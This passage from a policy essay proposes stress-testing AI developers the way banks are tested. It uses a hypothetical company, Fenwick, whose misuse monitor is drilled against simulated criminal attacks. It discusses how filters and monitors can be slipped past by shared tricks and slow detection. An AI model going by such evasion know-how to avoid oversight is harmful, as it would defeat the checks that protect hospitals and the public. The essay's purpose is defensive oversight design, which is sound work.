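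There is already one real case to examine. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, and Anthropic's logs should record how long the shutdown took. However, this pass mark is of little use for a model whose weights anyone can download. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence points out that developers can update or roll back a released model if they keep it on their own systems, but not if they publish its weights.

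Measuring harm in money allows losses to be compared directly with reserves, and a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, and $3.5 million is less than 0.1 per cent of that. Such a company would pass the stress test even if nobody answered its alerts all weekend. An insurer might demand better controls, but it would have to set its premiums using the same short incident record.

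A supervisor who wants a pass mark now should probably set a maximum response time, based on how much harm it will tolerate, and separately require every developer to show that it can suspend its models. Even a rough published limit would improve on current practice. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified, so a developer can't know what it has to fix.

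### Making the result credible

The law professor Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for Microsoft, that bank regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can limit the resulting damage. They were willing to run a rigorous test in 2009 because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support weak banks.

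A supervisor of Fenwick would have the same problem. Officials would be tempted to write an easy scenario if they knew that a bad result would alarm hospitals and attract criminals, and that they could do nothing about it. Before the test, they need a way to limit the damage from a failure, such as the power to restrict the new model's cyber abilities to customers whose identities Fenwick has checked. They could also arrange for outside engineers to watch Fenwick's alerts at night until it has hired its own.

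The government has shown that it can restrict AI developers, but it has not done so predictably. Lawfare reports that officials pressured OpenAI as well as Anthropic, then lifted the restrictions on both through informal negotiations. Fenwick's supervisor should decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and what Fenwick must do to end it.

Judge also notes that the 2009 regulators could base their scenario on hardships the economy was already facing. An AI supervisor could similarly run a test soon after a serious incident, when executives would find it harder to dismiss the scenario as far-fetched.

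Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress tests with methods that may be more useful for learning about risk than for triggering enforcement. That description fits the Bank of England's exploratory exercises, but not the Federal Reserve's annual test, which affects capital requirements. Microsoft builds AI models, so it has an interest in tests without penalties. Even so, a first test of Fenwick should be exploratory, because nobody yet knows whether 21 hours is a sensible limit. The supervisor should still set a deadline for repairs.

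People who would be embarrassed by a bad result should not write the scenario. Van Loo suggests that agencies create a senior post for imagining and analysing contingencies, including for the companies they oversee. His account of pandemic planning shows why the post needs to be permanent. In 2006, after an outbreak of bird flu, American financial regulators told banks to include pandemics in their operational plans. The outbreak was milder than feared, and the regulators did not update the instruction until March 2020. A dedicated scenario writer might have kept their attention on the subject.

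A good scenario becomes less useful if it never changes. Feldberg (2024) told a House of Representatives committee that the core structure of the Federal Reserve's scenarios had changed little in a decade, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had tried more varied exercises. If every AI developer trains its monitor to recognise attacks on clinics, criminals may find it equally easy to attack schools with any company's model.

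The supervisor could give every developer one common scenario, so that it can compare their times, and a second based on that developer's own near misses. Hughes proposes keeping the details secret until the drill, which would make both scenarios harder to rehearse. To spot weaknesses that companies share, Mehta proposes looking for cases where the same kind of trick gets past the safeguards of two or more developers. Fenwick's supervisor could try whatever defeated Fenwick's filter on the other companies' filters.

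### When to test again

Fenwick's result applies to one model, one set of safeguards and the people who were working that weekend. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends yearly tests for the largest and most complex banks and tests every two years for the next tier. Yearly tests would be too slow for the parts of Fenwick's test that depend on what its models can do. Mehta would match the time between reviews to the time AI capabilities take to double, which ranges from weeks to a few quarters.

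Companies tend to be vague about when they will repeat evaluations. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments to repeat them after a fixed time or a certain increase in training compute. One company promised only to repeat its tests at unspecified thresholds and to run them at a "relatively high frequency" during development.

A full drill is expensive and interrupts people's work, so the supervisor should repeat only the parts that a change affects.

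| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Fenwick is about to use a new model internally or release it | Cyber tests, the harm calculation and the simulated attacks on the monitor |
| Better tools double an existing model's task horizon | The harm calculation and the time limit |
| Someone finds a new way past the filter | Tests of the filter, within days |
| Fenwick changes its rota or its rules on suspending accounts | A live drill |
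| Twelve months pass without a drill | A live drill with a different story |

The supervisor should also be able to call a test without a listed reason. Otherwise Fenwick could avoid a test by describing a new model as an update of an old one.

### Whether the test would give false assurance

Suppose Fenwick repairs the weaknesses, contains the attack within 20 hours in the next drill, and announces that its new model has passed a government stress test. Hospitals then buy the model, and politicians turn to other matters. Critics could reasonably argue that everyone would have been safer without the test, because hospitals and politicians would have stayed cautious.

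The test is much better at identifying developers with poor controls than at confirming good controls, because a pass is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all developers have poor controls, and that these developers pass 60 per cent of the time because they have rehearsed, while those with good controls pass 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that a developer has poor controls falls only from 50 to 39 per cent. After a failure, it rises to 89 per cent.

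The American bank failures of 2023 are better evidence against leaving firms out of a stress test than against testing them. *Stressing the Stress Tests* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed because of predictable rises in interest rates, and that the American testing system is ill-suited to such risks. However, its criticism is strongest for smaller regional banks that did not face the annual test.

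Mehta considers a version of the objection that applies to any method borrowed from banking. The measures are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for careful supervision, and the agency in charge may not want to enforce anything. The method would then look rigorous but lack the conditions it needs to work. Mehta replies that the measures are a starting point, and that exercises should be used to calibrate them and could prove them wrong.

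That reply is convincing only if the supervisor treats the measures that way in public. The supervisor could publish the weaknesses that Fenwick has repaired and the dangers the drill did not cover, but not an overall grade. The law could also stop Fenwick from advertising the result, much as American banks may not disclose the confidential ratings that examiners give them. Without a test, the companies would still reassure the public. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct.

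The supervisor also needs to check its test against Fenwick's records of real misuse, in case the test is too easy. Suppose that, among the accounts Fenwick closed last year, misuse went on for a median of nine days before the monitor raised an alert. In the drill, the alerts came after 30 and 14 hours, so the organisers' imitation criminals were probably much easier to notice than real ones. If both accounts in the scenario had gone unnoticed for nine days, the group would have harmed about 110 clinics instead of 17. Even nine days may be an underestimate, because the records cover only the criminals Fenwick caught.
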